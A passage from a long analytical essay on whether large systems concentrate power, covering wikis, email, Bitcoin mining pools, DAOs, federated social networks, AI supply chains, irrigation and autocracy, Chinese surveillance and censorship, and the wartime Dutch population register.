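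The study is therefore good evidence that wikis become slower to admit new people to authority as they grow, but weak evidence that the people in charge dominate everyone else. Some of its wikis remained fairly democratic, though the study couldn't explain why. Piotr Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) followed the development of one Wikipedia policy, on whether readers can verify what an article says, and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. That is only one policy on one site, but Wikipedia is far larger than any wiki hosted by Wikia.

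Unlike Michels's socialists, wiki contributors can also take their work elsewhere, because they publish under a licence that lets anyone copy the whole site. In 2010 many volunteers who wrote the main World of Warcraft wiki disliked a new page design imposed by their host, Wikia, so they copied the wiki to another host. Wikia's successor, Fandom, bought that host in 2018, and in 2023 the volunteers moved again. Both times the old copy stayed online and competed with them for readers.

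### How much concentration growth explains

Some inequality would appear even if no one sought power or had an advantage. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert described a network that grows one member at a time. Each newcomer links to a few existing members and is more likely to choose those that already have many links, a pattern called preferential attachment. People often behave this way, for example when they link to a website they found through other links.

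In this model, a site's links grow with the square root of the network's size. A site that joined when the network was a hundredth of its present size now has about 10 times (√100) as many links as a newcomer. The first 1 percent of sites together hold 10 percent (√0.01) of all links, compared with about 3 percent if newcomers chose which sites to link to at random. Counting only the links that sites receive, and not those they make when they join, raises the 10 percent figure to about 19 percent.

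The Gini coefficient also measures this, ranging from 0 when all members have the same amount to 1 when one member has everything. In the standard model it is about 0.33, or 0.67 for links received.

When the top 1 percent hold far more than the tenth or fifth that the model predicts, something else must be contributing. The model also predicts that the oldest members will be the largest, but Google became the largest search engine despite appearing years after the first ones. Economies of scale, the cost of security and spam protection, and convenience probably also contribute.

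### Size and the power to exclude

A company can serve most people without being able to stop anyone from using a service. A baker who sells bread to half a town can't make anyone go hungry if flour is cheap and there are three other bakeries, but he could if he owned the only mill. Measures of concentration usually count customers and don't show whether a company controls something its competitors need.

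In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), Mark Nottingham, an engineer who has worked on web standards since the late 1990s, calls an internet function centralized when only one party or a small group can observe, capture, control or profit from it. He regards users' ability to switch providers as a core protection against centralization.

Users can switch only if they have somewhere to go. Open standards let another company offer the same service and still reach the same people. Portability lets users take their contacts and records with them. A right to copy the system, as with the wikis, lets users leave by starting their own version, even if no rival exists yet. When a system with a large share of users has none of these, its users are locked in.

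### The internet

In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?* (2023), Nottingham described the Internet as a network meant to connect peers without letting a few gain power over it. Nobody needs permission to connect a new service, and anyone can set up a mail server that exchanges messages with every other.

Few people run their own mail servers now. Nottingham blames spam for much of this. Defences against it have become so complicated that running a mail server is a job for specialists, and organizations hand it to a large provider. Enze Liu and colleagues (2021) found that a handful of companies had a dominant and growing role in handling mail for internet domains. A large provider can also treat a small server's messages as spam, and the small server's operator has little recourse. Since February 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to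 Gmail users to meet its authentication rules. The rules are sensible and make forgery harder, but one company set them for much of the world.

Email is still open in that someone who leaves Gmail can write to everyone who stayed, and can keep their address if they own its domain name. Chat services could also exchange messages, through an open standard called XMPP, but they didn't have to. Google's chat service connected to others for several years, until Google replaced it in 2013 with one that didn't. To comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act, Meta started letting WhatsApp users in Europe exchange messages with people on other apps in late 2025, though only small services had joined.

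Websites now depend on a few suppliers too. Aqsa Kashaf and colleagues (2020) found that 89 percent of the 100,000 most popular sites relied critically on outside companies for functions such as looking up addresses or delivering pages. In mid-2025, Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, the rented computers on which much of the internet runs. A partial failure of Amazon's cloud in October 2025 interrupted Signal, a messaging service that exists to protect people from surveillance. Nottingham points out that customers can move to another cloud or use two at once, so this is less serious than dependence on a single supplier. However, both options are expensive for a small organization.

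Some functions need a single authority. Two websites can't have the same name, so someone must keep the master list. ICANN, a body with representatives of governments, companies and users, does this, though some critics reject its authority as illegitimate. Control has decreased in some areas. Network operators on the early web could read and alter pages on their way to the reader, but widespread encryption has mostly ended that. Engineers' intentions therefore mattered, but more for limiting particular powers than for preventing overall concentration, which Nottingham said has "a habit of popping up elsewhere".

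### Bitcoin

Bitcoin's anonymous creator wanted a currency that needed no bank. "Miners" compete to add the next block of transactions to a public record, and each miner's chance of winning is proportional to their computing power. A new block appears about every ten minutes.

Bitcoin's design lets anyone mine, but it also makes mining a lottery. By late 2025, someone with five modern machines had about a millionth of the network's computing power and could expect to win one block every 19 years. So miners join pools, which share the winnings in proportion to the work each member does. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the two largest pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, had about 43 percent of all computing power, and the top four had over 65 percent. It explains pooling mainly by the strategic value of belonging to a coalition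 that could control the network. A simpler explanation seems to be that miners want a steady income, which would lead them to join pools even if none of them wanted control.

Pool operators don't own most of the machines, but they usually choose which transactions go into a block. If pools with 65 percent of the computing power refused to process one person's payments, the other 35 percent would still include them, and a payment would take about 29 minutes on average instead of 10 (10 ÷ 0.35). But any group with more than half the power could also ignore every block that contained the payment, and then it would never go through. So the top four pools could exclude people if they cooperated and their miners stayed with them.

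History suggests that Bitcoin miners might leave a pool that abused its power. In 2014 the pool GHash.io briefly reached about half of the network's computing power. Miners began to switch pools, which takes only a change of settings, and GHash.io promised to stay below 40 percent. In 2021 the American company Marathon announced that its pool would process only transactions that complied with US sanctions, but it dropped the policy within about a month after protests. In both cases, the community was watching for this kind of abuse, and neither pool was acting under a government order.

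Changing the technology has helped less. In 2019 Monero, a rival currency, adopted a mining method that favours ordinary processors over specialized machines. *Lattice* (2026), a proposal for a new currency, acknowledges that Monero mining still drifted towards pools, cloud services and dedicated servers. In August 2025 the Qubic project claimed to control more than half of Monero's mining power. Others disputed the figure, but Qubic did replace several blocks that other miners had found. Letting ordinary computers take part also makes it easier for an attacker to gather them. *Lattice* favours making mining alone so easy and worthwhile that fewer people want to join a pool. It also considers pools whose members choose the transactions themselves, which would remove most of a pool's power to exclude transactions even if the pool stayed large.

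### Organizations that sell votes

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a fund or service whose rules run as software on a blockchain. Its token holders vote on changes, usually with one vote per token. Together, large DAOs hold more than $8 billion.

Token ownership in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) is extremely concentrated. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found Gini coefficients above 0.99 for token holdings in four well-known DAOs, including the trading service Uniswap and the lender Aave, far above the 0.33 or 0.67 that preferential attachment produces. Even Nouns, the most equal DAO it examined, had a coefficient of 0.75, and nine holders had half the supply. These figures may overstate concentration, because millions of nearly empty accounts push the coefficient up, and an exchange's account may hold tokens for thousands of customers.

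Measures of actual voting avoid most of that problem and give similar results. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each had more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2 percent of the voting power. According to *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025), Feichtinger and colleagues found that fewer than ten participants had control in 17 of the 21 systems they studied. Low turnout makes it easier to dominate a vote. Typically only about 5 percent of circulating tokens are used to vote, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), so just over 2.5 percent is enough to win. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) adds that small holders may follow others, which ownership figures don't show.

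Attempts to fix the problem have sometimes made it worse. Many DAOs let holders who are too busy to vote delegate their votes. Pahari (2026) argues in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that delegation concentrates power, as do rules that make holders register or lock up their tokens, even though DAOs introduced these mechanisms to improve security or participation.

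Another proposed remedy is to count the square root of each person's tokens, so that someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes rather than 10,000. But the software applies this rule to each account, and one person can have many accounts. If the holder splits the tokens among 100 accounts, each has 100 tokens and 10 votes, for a total of 1,000 votes. With 10,000 accounts, the holder is back to 10,000 votes. Preventing this requires someone to check people's identities.

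DAOs are a weaker test of intent than the internet. Their founders wanted to do without a central operator, but they also gave or sold large blocks of votes to themselves and their investors, as companies do with shares. Concentrated voting power is roughly what one would expect from that decision. The main protection for ordinary users is that the software is usually public, so they can leave for a copy of it. In 2020 the newcomer SushiSwap copied Uniswap's code, offered users tokens and within weeks drew away hundreds of millions of dollars in deposits. Uniswap responded by giving tokens to its own past users. A minority that leaves with a copy of the code has to start without the treasury, though.

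### Federated social networks

Mastodon, released in 2016, is a social network of thousands of independent servers whose users can follow people on other servers. Aravindh Raman and colleagues (2019) found that the largest 5 percent of servers had about 90 percent of the users. By comparison, in the standard growth model, the top 5 percent of nodes would hold 22 percent of all links, or 40 percent if only links received are counted.

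Convenience explains much of the difference. Newcomers found it confusing to choose a server, so in 2023 Rochko changed the app to suggest mastodon.social, which his own organization runs. By 2025 that server had roughly a third of Mastodon's active users. The change probably brought in people who would otherwise have given up, but it also made the network somewhat more centralized. This fits Michels's theory of oligarchy, though Rochko's decision to give up control of the project to a non-profit organization in 2025 fits it less well.

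Bluesky, a newer network, had about 40 million registered users by the end of 2025, nearly all of them on servers that one company runs, so in practice it is hardly decentralized. But its design separates the app from the underlying network. When the company blocked people in Mississippi in August 2025 because it objected to a state law requiring age checks, the block applied only to its own app. People in the state could still reach the network through other developers' apps, though few would have known how.

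Mastodon users can move their followers to another server, but not their old posts. Server operators can cut off another server entirely, which they often do to block harassment. The ability to cut off servers gives the largest ones some of the power over small ones that Gmail has over small mail servers.

### Artificial intelligence

Nobody designed the AI industry to be decentralized, so its concentration is little evidence of whether intentions can fail. The useful question is whether AI has the conditions that let people leave a large email provider or a mining pool. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists concentration of power among the risks that can arise from AI without any single actor intending it.

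Rising training costs point towards concentration, because few organizations can keep up with them. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion for a single model by 2027. However, matching the previous year's best model is much cheaper. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of a model close to the leading ones had cost about $5.6 million, not counting research, earlier experiments or the purchase of its chips.

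In AI, the power to exclude is strongest in chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Since October 2022 the American government has used these dependencies to restrict what Chinese companies can buy, although it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. Chip design is becoming somewhat more competitive, because Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all offer alternatives, but manufacturing isn't, and a new factory takes years to build.

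Most developers rent their computers from cloud companies, and that market is as concentrated for them as it is for the rest of the internet. Some cloud companies also sell AI models or own stakes in the companies that make them. A developer can change clouds more easily than a country can change chip suppliers, so cloud companies have less power to exclude customers. But moving costs more as a business stores more of its data in one place.

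Open-weight models work against centralization because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, put the gap between these models and the best closed ones at about a year in late 2024, about three months in October 2025 and about four months in May 2026. Its methods differed somewhat between estimates, but the gap seems to have narrowed a lot and then stopped narrowing. A four-month delay hardly matters to a shop owner who wants help with the accounts, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital defending its computers from someone with the newest model.

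In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its Claude models amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, which makes programming tools. Windsurf could turn to other suppliers, and nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model it had already downloaded. But this protection depends on a few companies continuing to release strong models at their own expense. If they stopped, people could keep the models they had downloaded, but those would slowly become less useful.

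A person can own a copy of an open model and still be unable to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory. That takes eight data-centre chips, which cost far more than a household or small clinic can afford. Many companies can compete to host the same model, which keeps prices down and makes switching easy, but users who can't run it themselves still depend on a host.

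People can run small models on their own computers without anyone's permission, and these models are improving quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single high-end home graphics card matched the best models of about nine months to a year earlier. If most tasks need only modest ability, small models may do more for independence than a narrow gap at the frontier, but they will do little if the valuable tasks always need the newest model.

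The protocols that connect AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are the least settled. Anthropic published a standard for connecting models to outside tools in 2024, and Google published one for communication between agents in 2025. Both companies have since handed their standards to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, so no single company formally owns either, the same open arrangement that email began with.

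*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organization governs, agents from several organizations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. The more open the system, the less any one organization can do about fraud or failure. Spam pushed email users towards large providers, and harmful agents could similarly push people towards large companies that vouch for some agents and block the rest.

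There are early signs of this. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI companies' data-collecting programs on new customers' sites unless the owner allowed them. Many publishers welcomed the choice. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon for its users, arguing that the agent had to identify itself. Perplexity said Amazon was bullying a rival that let customers shop as they liked. Amazon may have a good case about security, but it also offers its own shopping assistant, so an agent's access to the largest online shops could depend on a competitor's permission.

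## Have large systems made governments more authoritarian?

Amazon can keep a customer's software out of its shop, but it can't arrest the customer, as a government can. It therefore matters a great deal whether large systems make governments more authoritarian.

Authoritarian governments often run very large systems, but this is only weak evidence that the systems made them more authoritarian. A government may have built its system because it already wanted control, or something else, such as a long war, may have led to both the system and the authoritarianism. Critics of large systems therefore need evidence that the systems changed the governments.

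### Water and despotism

The historian Karl Wittfogel made the classic argument that a large system can create despots. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), he argued that farmers in dry countries could not build and maintain big dams and canals on their own, and that the leaders who directed the thousands of labourers needed gradually became despots. In his account, controlling the water let these leaders oppress their subjects more than European kings could without fearing a revolt. His examples included ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, China and the Inca empire. His theory depended on scale, and he treated Japan as a different case because its landscape kept irrigation works small and local.

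Wittfogel also thought that these despots left villagers some freedom in small matters, which he called a "beggars' democracy", because supervising every village would have cost more than it brought in. If he was right, cheap surveillance would threaten that freedom.

Part of the theory is wrong, because archaeologists have found that states existed centuries, and sometimes millennia, before large-scale irrigation, as the University of Copenhagen economists Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender acknowledge in *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2012). But a ruler already in power can still gain a great deal from canals. A later draft of *Irrigation and Autocracy* gives the example of Hunza, in what is now Pakistan. Until the late eighteenth century it was three small states, whose rulers held mostly nominal power. Mir Silim Khan then united the three and ordered massive irrigation works, which made him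 much more powerful. His officials gave villagers a timetable for planting, watering and harvesting, and fined anyone who didn't follow it.

### Measuring dependence on irrigation

Bentzen and her colleagues asked whether countries that depended on irrigation in the past are more autocratic today, leaving aside the origin of states. They couldn't simply compare how much countries irrigate now, because autocrats may be better at building large works and the area equipped for irrigation grew about fivefold in the twentieth century.

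The economists used geography instead. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has estimated how much irrigation would raise crop yields, given the soil, rain, sunlight and temperature, in squares of land about nine kilometres across that are near a water source. The economists divided the area where irrigation would more than double the yield by the total area suitable for farming. Egypt scores 1, Argentina 0.42 and the United Kingdom 0. No government can have caused its own score, so this measure rules out the possibility that autocracy produced the irrigation.

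For the outcome they used the Polity index, which runs from −10 for the least democratic countries to 10 for the most. In the published version, Bentzen and colleagues (2017) put the gap between countries that depended on irrigation and countries that relied on rain at about six points. The draft shows how much this depends on the comparison:

| Countries compared | Gap in Polity points |
|---|---|
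| All, with no adjustment | 9.7 |
| All, within the same continent | 5.8 |
| Same, adjusting for oil, minerals, diamonds and plantation crops | 5.4 |
| Same, adjusting for religion and for ethnic and linguistic divisions | 3.5 |
| Never colonized, within the same continent | 11.4 |
| Former colonies, within the same continent | 3.4 |

Adjusting for religion shrinks the gap, partly because most Muslim countries have dry climates, and leaves the estimate only weakly significant. It's hard to say whether that adjustment is right, since religious habits may themselves reflect how people have farmed. The gap is smaller among former colonies, which fits the idea that European rule weakened the effect of older institutions.

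The draft illustrates the size of the effect with Algeria, which scores 0.79 for irrigation potential, and Turkey, which scores 0.08. If the full range of irrigation potential corresponds to six points on the democracy scale, this difference would produce a gap of about 4.3 points (0.71 × 6). The actual gap in 2010 was 5. Turkey has since become much less democratic while its rainfall has stayed much the same, so geography can explain a general tendency but not what happens in a particular country.

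### Landlords and harvests

The economists think irrigation made governments more authoritarian mainly by strengthening landowners. Canal water is valuable and easy to control, because it can be guarded near the source. Rich families and governments could pay for canals that small farmers couldn't afford. A landlord who knew how much water a field had received could also predict its harvest and punish a tenant who handed over too little, so he could own a lot of land without living near it. Tax collectors could predict harvests too. In Egypt, officials estimated the harvest from the height of the Nile flood and set taxes in advance. A ruler who can tax so easily has less need to offer his subjects a say in return.

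Ancient Mesopotamia fits this account. A small elite held the land in the south, which depended on the Tigris and Euphrates, while independent farmers were common in the rain-fed north. Bentzen and colleagues also found that dependence on irrigation predicts unequal land ownership, both in modern countries and in premodern societies that ethnographers described. In the draft's sample of 770 such societies, those with full irrigation potential were about 32 percentage points more likely than those with none to be ruled by an elite that controlled scarce resources, after adjusting for continent and language group. Only about one society in twenty had such an elite, though.

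The last step of the argument, from landlords to autocracy, is less certain. *Landowners and Democracy* points out that nobody had directly tested, across many countries, the popular idea that landowners oppose democracy. It also describes cases where landowners supported democracy to restrain the army.

The irrigation research is good evidence against the objection that autocrats simply build more canals, but weaker evidence against the possibility that dry places differ in some other way that favours autocracy. Irrigation potential is also a rough measure of past irrigation, since its correlation with actual irrigation in the premodern societies was only 0.31. Within countries, people in regions with high potential were less favourable to democracy, but only by about 0.06 on a four-point scale.

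In the draft, the economists found no clear relationship between autocracy and the area equipped for irrigation in 2000 when they compared countries within continents, which suggests that timing matters. Modern pumps let a farmer reach groundwater without anyone's permission, and many countries had courts and parliaments before they expanded their canals. So the theory implies that a large system is most dangerous when a few people can control it and no institution can yet stop them.

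### War as a rival explanation

War may have contributed more than irrigation to the rise of large states. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. It used Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists have recorded the features of past societies century by century. The best-supported explanation combined rising farm productivity with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

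The study measured productivity as tons of the main starchy crop per hectare per year, according to a summary in Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time*. Irrigation could therefore have helped states grow by feeding more people, whether or not anyone controlled the water.

Because Seshat covers long periods, researchers can check whether iron weapons spread before or after states grew, which they couldn't do with data on modern countries from a single point in time. But the study measures social complexity, which includes government institutions, infrastructure and systems of exchange, rather than autocracy. Rome was a complex society both as a republic and under the emperors. The study therefore weakens Wittfogel's account of how great states arose, but it provides little evidence about how their rulers behaved.

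It is also hard to check independently. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of this kind of research, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity. Six of them used Seshat, so a mistake in the databank could affect most of these studies. In 2021 a team that included Turchin retracted a different Seshat study from *Nature* after critics objected to how it treated gaps in the records.

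### Farmers who kept control of the water

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes farmers who run irrigation systems without a despot. In one example, 84 farmers who shared two canals in Valencia, Spain, met in 1435 to write down their rules. Farmers on each canal still elect officers, who form a Water Tribunal that hears disputes. The arrangement has outlasted several dynasties and Franco's dictatorship.

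Bentzen and her colleagues accept that decentralized irrigation systems exist, but argue that they tend not to last as long as centralized ones and are easy for a ruler to seize. Valencia's system doesn't fit this argument well. But Ostrom deliberately chose arrangements that had survived, so her examples can't show how often rulers took over others like them.

Elinor Ostrom compared shared resource systems that had lasted with ones that had failed. In those that lasted, the users could change the rules themselves, and the people who enforced the rules were users or answered to them. In Valencia, a farmer waiting for his turn to irrigate watches the one before him, because any delay leaves him with less water. Small fines for a first offence and a cheap local court also gave users less reason to leave disputes to a powerful outsider. Governments at least tolerated the users' right to organize,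 and larger systems consisted of smaller groups that kept their own rules.

Work by Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner in Nepal (1993) suggests another condition. Farmers near the top of a canal can take most of the water, but many dams in Nepal were simple structures that had to be rebuilt after floods. The farmers at the top needed the labour of those at the bottom, who could bargain for a fair share. Where a project had built a permanent dam, the farmers at the bottom tended to get less water, because the others no longer needed their labour. Like Mitchell's coal miners, these farmers had influence over a system while it depended on their work.

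The American anthropologist Stephen Lansing studied a larger network in Bali, where groups of rice farmers called *subaks* share water from the same rivers. If every *subak* plants at the same time, they all need water at once, but if they all plant at different times, rats and insects can move from field to field throughout the year. Lansing's *Priests and Programmers* (1991) describes how neighbouring *subaks* agree on a common schedule at meetings linked to a network of water temples. In the 1970s the Indonesian government urged farmers to plant new varieties of rice as often as they could. Pests spread and water ran short, and many farmers went back to the temple schedules.

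Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer (1993) then simulated 172 *subaks* along two rivers. Each copied the schedule of its most successful neighbour, and the simulated farmers soon formed groups much like the real temple networks, with high yields. The simulation shows that coordination across a river can arise without a central authority, but not that Bali's did. The anthropologist Brigitte Hauser-Schäublin (2003) argued that Balinese kings were more involved with the temples than Lansing acknowledged.

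Bali was not a democracy. Its kings taxed the farmers and sold some of their subjects as slaves. Users can keep control of a system and still live under an authoritarian government, which is a reason to treat how a system is run and how a state is run as separate questions. Similarly, Bentzen and her colleagues found that irrigation had no effect on whether villages elected their headman in the premodern societies they studied.

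Ostrom's cases each involved at most about 15,000 people, but the Netherlands has kept local control of water management across the whole country. Dutch farmers and towns began forming water boards in the Middle Ages to manage dikes and drainage. The 21 boards that remain raise their own taxes and hold elections, although landowners long had most of the votes.

### Facial recognition in China

Irrigation officials could predict a harvest but had no easy way to watch each farmer. Facial recognition makes it much easier to watch individuals. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether the technology strengthens an existing autocracy. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts and the records of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software.

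The economists first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy this software. Prefectures with more unrest in one quarter bought more in the next, but both could have had a common cause, such as a local recession. So they also looked at differences in unrest caused by the weather, since a storm can keep people at home while people elsewhere are protesting. Purchases rose after this kind of unrest too. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Police departments that had bought the software later hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

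They also tested whether the software reduces unrest, by comparing how much unrest followed good protest weather in prefectures with different amounts of police software. In an average prefecture, a one standard deviation improvement in the weather for protest went with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest (a standard deviation is a measure of normal variation). In a prefecture with one standard deviation more software, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. Software and cameras together reduced the effect by more than half, while cameras alone did not. Software bought by other government bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to better-run local governments.

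Although the weather is random, the amount of software isn't, because the police chose where to buy it. Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats reported in the news. The main estimate of the software's effect is also not very precise.

The companies also benefited. Two years after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, including products for ordinary businesses. The economists concluded that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, but they did not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

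The Communist Party had governed China for more than sixty years before it bought any of this software, so the regime chose the system. There is evidence that the system then made the regime harder to challenge. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) provides better evidence that surveillance changes what a government does. It compares Chinese counties before and after they joined an earlier police surveillance project. After joining, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public services. Xu's explanation is that officials who can identify their opponents no longer need to keep everybody content.

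The effects can also outlast the government. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring East German counties where the Stasi, the Communist secret police, had employed different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another less and earned less.

### What repression hides from the censor

People who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so software that detects opinions has less to learn from. Facial recognition software mostly avoids this problem. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts criticize the government, and censors use them to train a program. After a wave of arrests, nine in ten critics fall silent and half of the rest switch to puns. That leaves 500 plain examples, and the program may not recognize the puns as criticism.

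The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. He also found that accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people start to say what they really think, and that adding more data did not easily solve the problem. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) praised him for testing an argument that its author and others had made in *Foreign Affairs* without such evidence. Yang defended the argument again in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025). In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described the same difficulty, and noted that people keep inventing homophones, euphemisms and cultural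 references to avoid detection.

Here the regime affects the system, because the government's repression makes its own tools worse. But Yang and Margaret Roberts pointed out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies help train the AI that authoritarian governments use. Chinese speakers in Taiwan or Canada can criticize Beijing openly, and a language model can learn from what they write.

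A leak in 2025 suggests that censors are trying to do something like this. *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (TechCrunch, 2025) described a database of 133,000 examples meant to help a language model find sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and an old saying about the loss of power, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter." The reporters could not establish who had built the system or how well it worked. Still, a model that can already interpret old sayings may need far fewer examples than the software Yang tested.

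Surveillance may fail to predict dissent and still help a government punish it. In late 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest the country's Covid restrictions. Censors had no slogan to search for, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. But the police used phone data and facial recognition to track down some of the protesters, according to *How China's Police Used Phones and Faces to Track Protesters* (*The New York Times*, 2022).

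### Selling surveillance abroad

If surveillance systems make governments more authoritarian, countries should become more authoritarian after importing them. Beraja and his colleagues found that a politically motivated police contract roughly tripled the likelihood that a Chinese company would begin to export. In a second paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), they found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy China's facial-recognition technology, especially in years of unrest. They did not see this pattern in purchases of American AI. The purchases of Chinese technology coincided with a decline in the buyers' institutions but may not have caused it, since a government that fears unrest might buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year.

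Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter came closer to separating the two in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a study of the Chinese company Huawei's projects in Africa. More digital repression followed the projects in autocracies, but they found no effect in democracies, which they attributed partly to stronger institutions and a more active civil society. This result fits Scott's theory too, since he named a weak civil society as one of his conditions for disaster. But the comparison is not an experiment, because Huawei and its customers chose where the projects went.

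Authoritarian governments can also buy surveillance technology from companies in democracies. In 2025 the Associated Press reported, based on thousands of documents, that American companies had sold Chinese police much of the technology behind their surveillance, sometimes marketing it as a policing tool.

### Democracies with large systems

Democracies have built systems on the same scale. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein reported that 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more of it, and his figures show whether a government had such systems, not how it used them. But they show that having one is a poor sign of how authoritarian a government is, as was also true of nuclear power.

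The American West is the closest democratic counterpart to Wittfogel's empires. The historian Donald Worster argued in *Rivers of Empire* (1985) that federal dams and canals had created a hydraulic society there, in which officials and large growers held the power. The concentration of land and water resembles what Bentzen and her colleagues describe. But unlike Pharaoh's subjects, Californians could vote on such projects, and in 1982 they rejected by a wide margin a huge new canal that the state government wanted.

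Surveillance is harder to vote on, because people often don't know about it. After 2001 the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress ended the programme in 2015, after Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked secret documents about it. In Britain, Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won a court ruling in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force later resumed using it under revised rules, and other forces adopted it. Courts and voters in these countries have limited large systems more often than they have removed them.

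India is the hardest case to interpret. Its biometric identity register, Aadhaar, has enrolled more than 1.3 billion people since 2010. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed the government to require it for welfare and taxes, but stopped private companies from demanding it. Three years later V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that rates democracies, reclassified India as an electoral autocracy, a judgment the Indian government rejects. V-Dem's main reasons were pressure on the media, civil society and government critics, which the government could have applied without the register, though a critic could cite the timing as evidence of a link.

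## Can good intentions offset the risks that come with scale?

The founders of Aadhaar, India's biometric ID system, wanted welfare payments to reach the right people, and the Supreme Court has since limited who can demand a person's ID number. But residents who trust both the founders and the court still don't know what a later government will do with the register.

Good intentions can fail in four ways. Competition from less scrupulous rivals can force a builder to abandon them. The system can pass to someone with different aims. The builder can be sincere but wrong about what the system will do. The intentions may also exist only as statements that nobody can enforce. Choosing better people to build large systems might make sincere mistakes rarer, but it does little about the other three problems.

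### The Dutch population register

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, who ran the Dutch statistics office, reported that the Netherlands would soon have a register following each resident "from cradle to grave". Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, quote him as expecting it to simplify the work of town halls and help social research. Each person's card listed their religion, among other things. DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0* says he also wanted to use statistics to plan and "improve" the population, a common ambition at the time. But there is no sign that he had persecution in mind.

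J. L. Lentz, who later ran the registration office, designed an identity card to go with the register. The Dutch government rejected it early in 1940, arguing that compulsory cards treated every citizen as a suspect. Germany invaded in May, and Lentz offered his card to the occupiers. It was very hard to forge, and they made it compulsory in 1941.

In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register. Nearly all did, partly because town halls had already recorded the religion of most of them. Lentz quickly used the general system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. Officials stamped a J on Jewish people's cards, and a policeman who doubted a card could ask the central office in The Hague to compare it with its own copy. This made a false name much less useful than in a country where the police had no records to check.

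Under German occupation, the Dutch could no longer vote to abolish the population register. In March 1943 a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam registry and destroyed about 15 percent of its cards. The Germans executed twelve people for the attack. In April 1944, at the resistance's request, British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central copies, killing about 60 people.

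Seltzer and Anderson report that 73 percent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. About 140,000 Jews lived in the Netherlands, so at the Belgian rate roughly 46,000 fewer would have died (0.33 × 140,000). France had much weaker records. It had no national population register, and its census had not asked about religion since the 1870s, so police had to build a file of Jews from compulsory declarations.

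The register can't explain the whole gap. The Netherlands had a civilian Nazi administration with a strong police force, while the German army ran Belgium and the occupied part of France. Southern France had no German troops until late 1942, and the Dutch had no mountains or neutral border nearby. Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes later compared places inside the Netherlands and found that survival ranged from about a fifth of Jews in some northern provinces to about half in Utrecht, even though all these places had the same register. Croes thought one important reason was how fiercely the police hunted for people in hiding. But a comparison within the Netherlands can't show how many Jews would have survived without the register.

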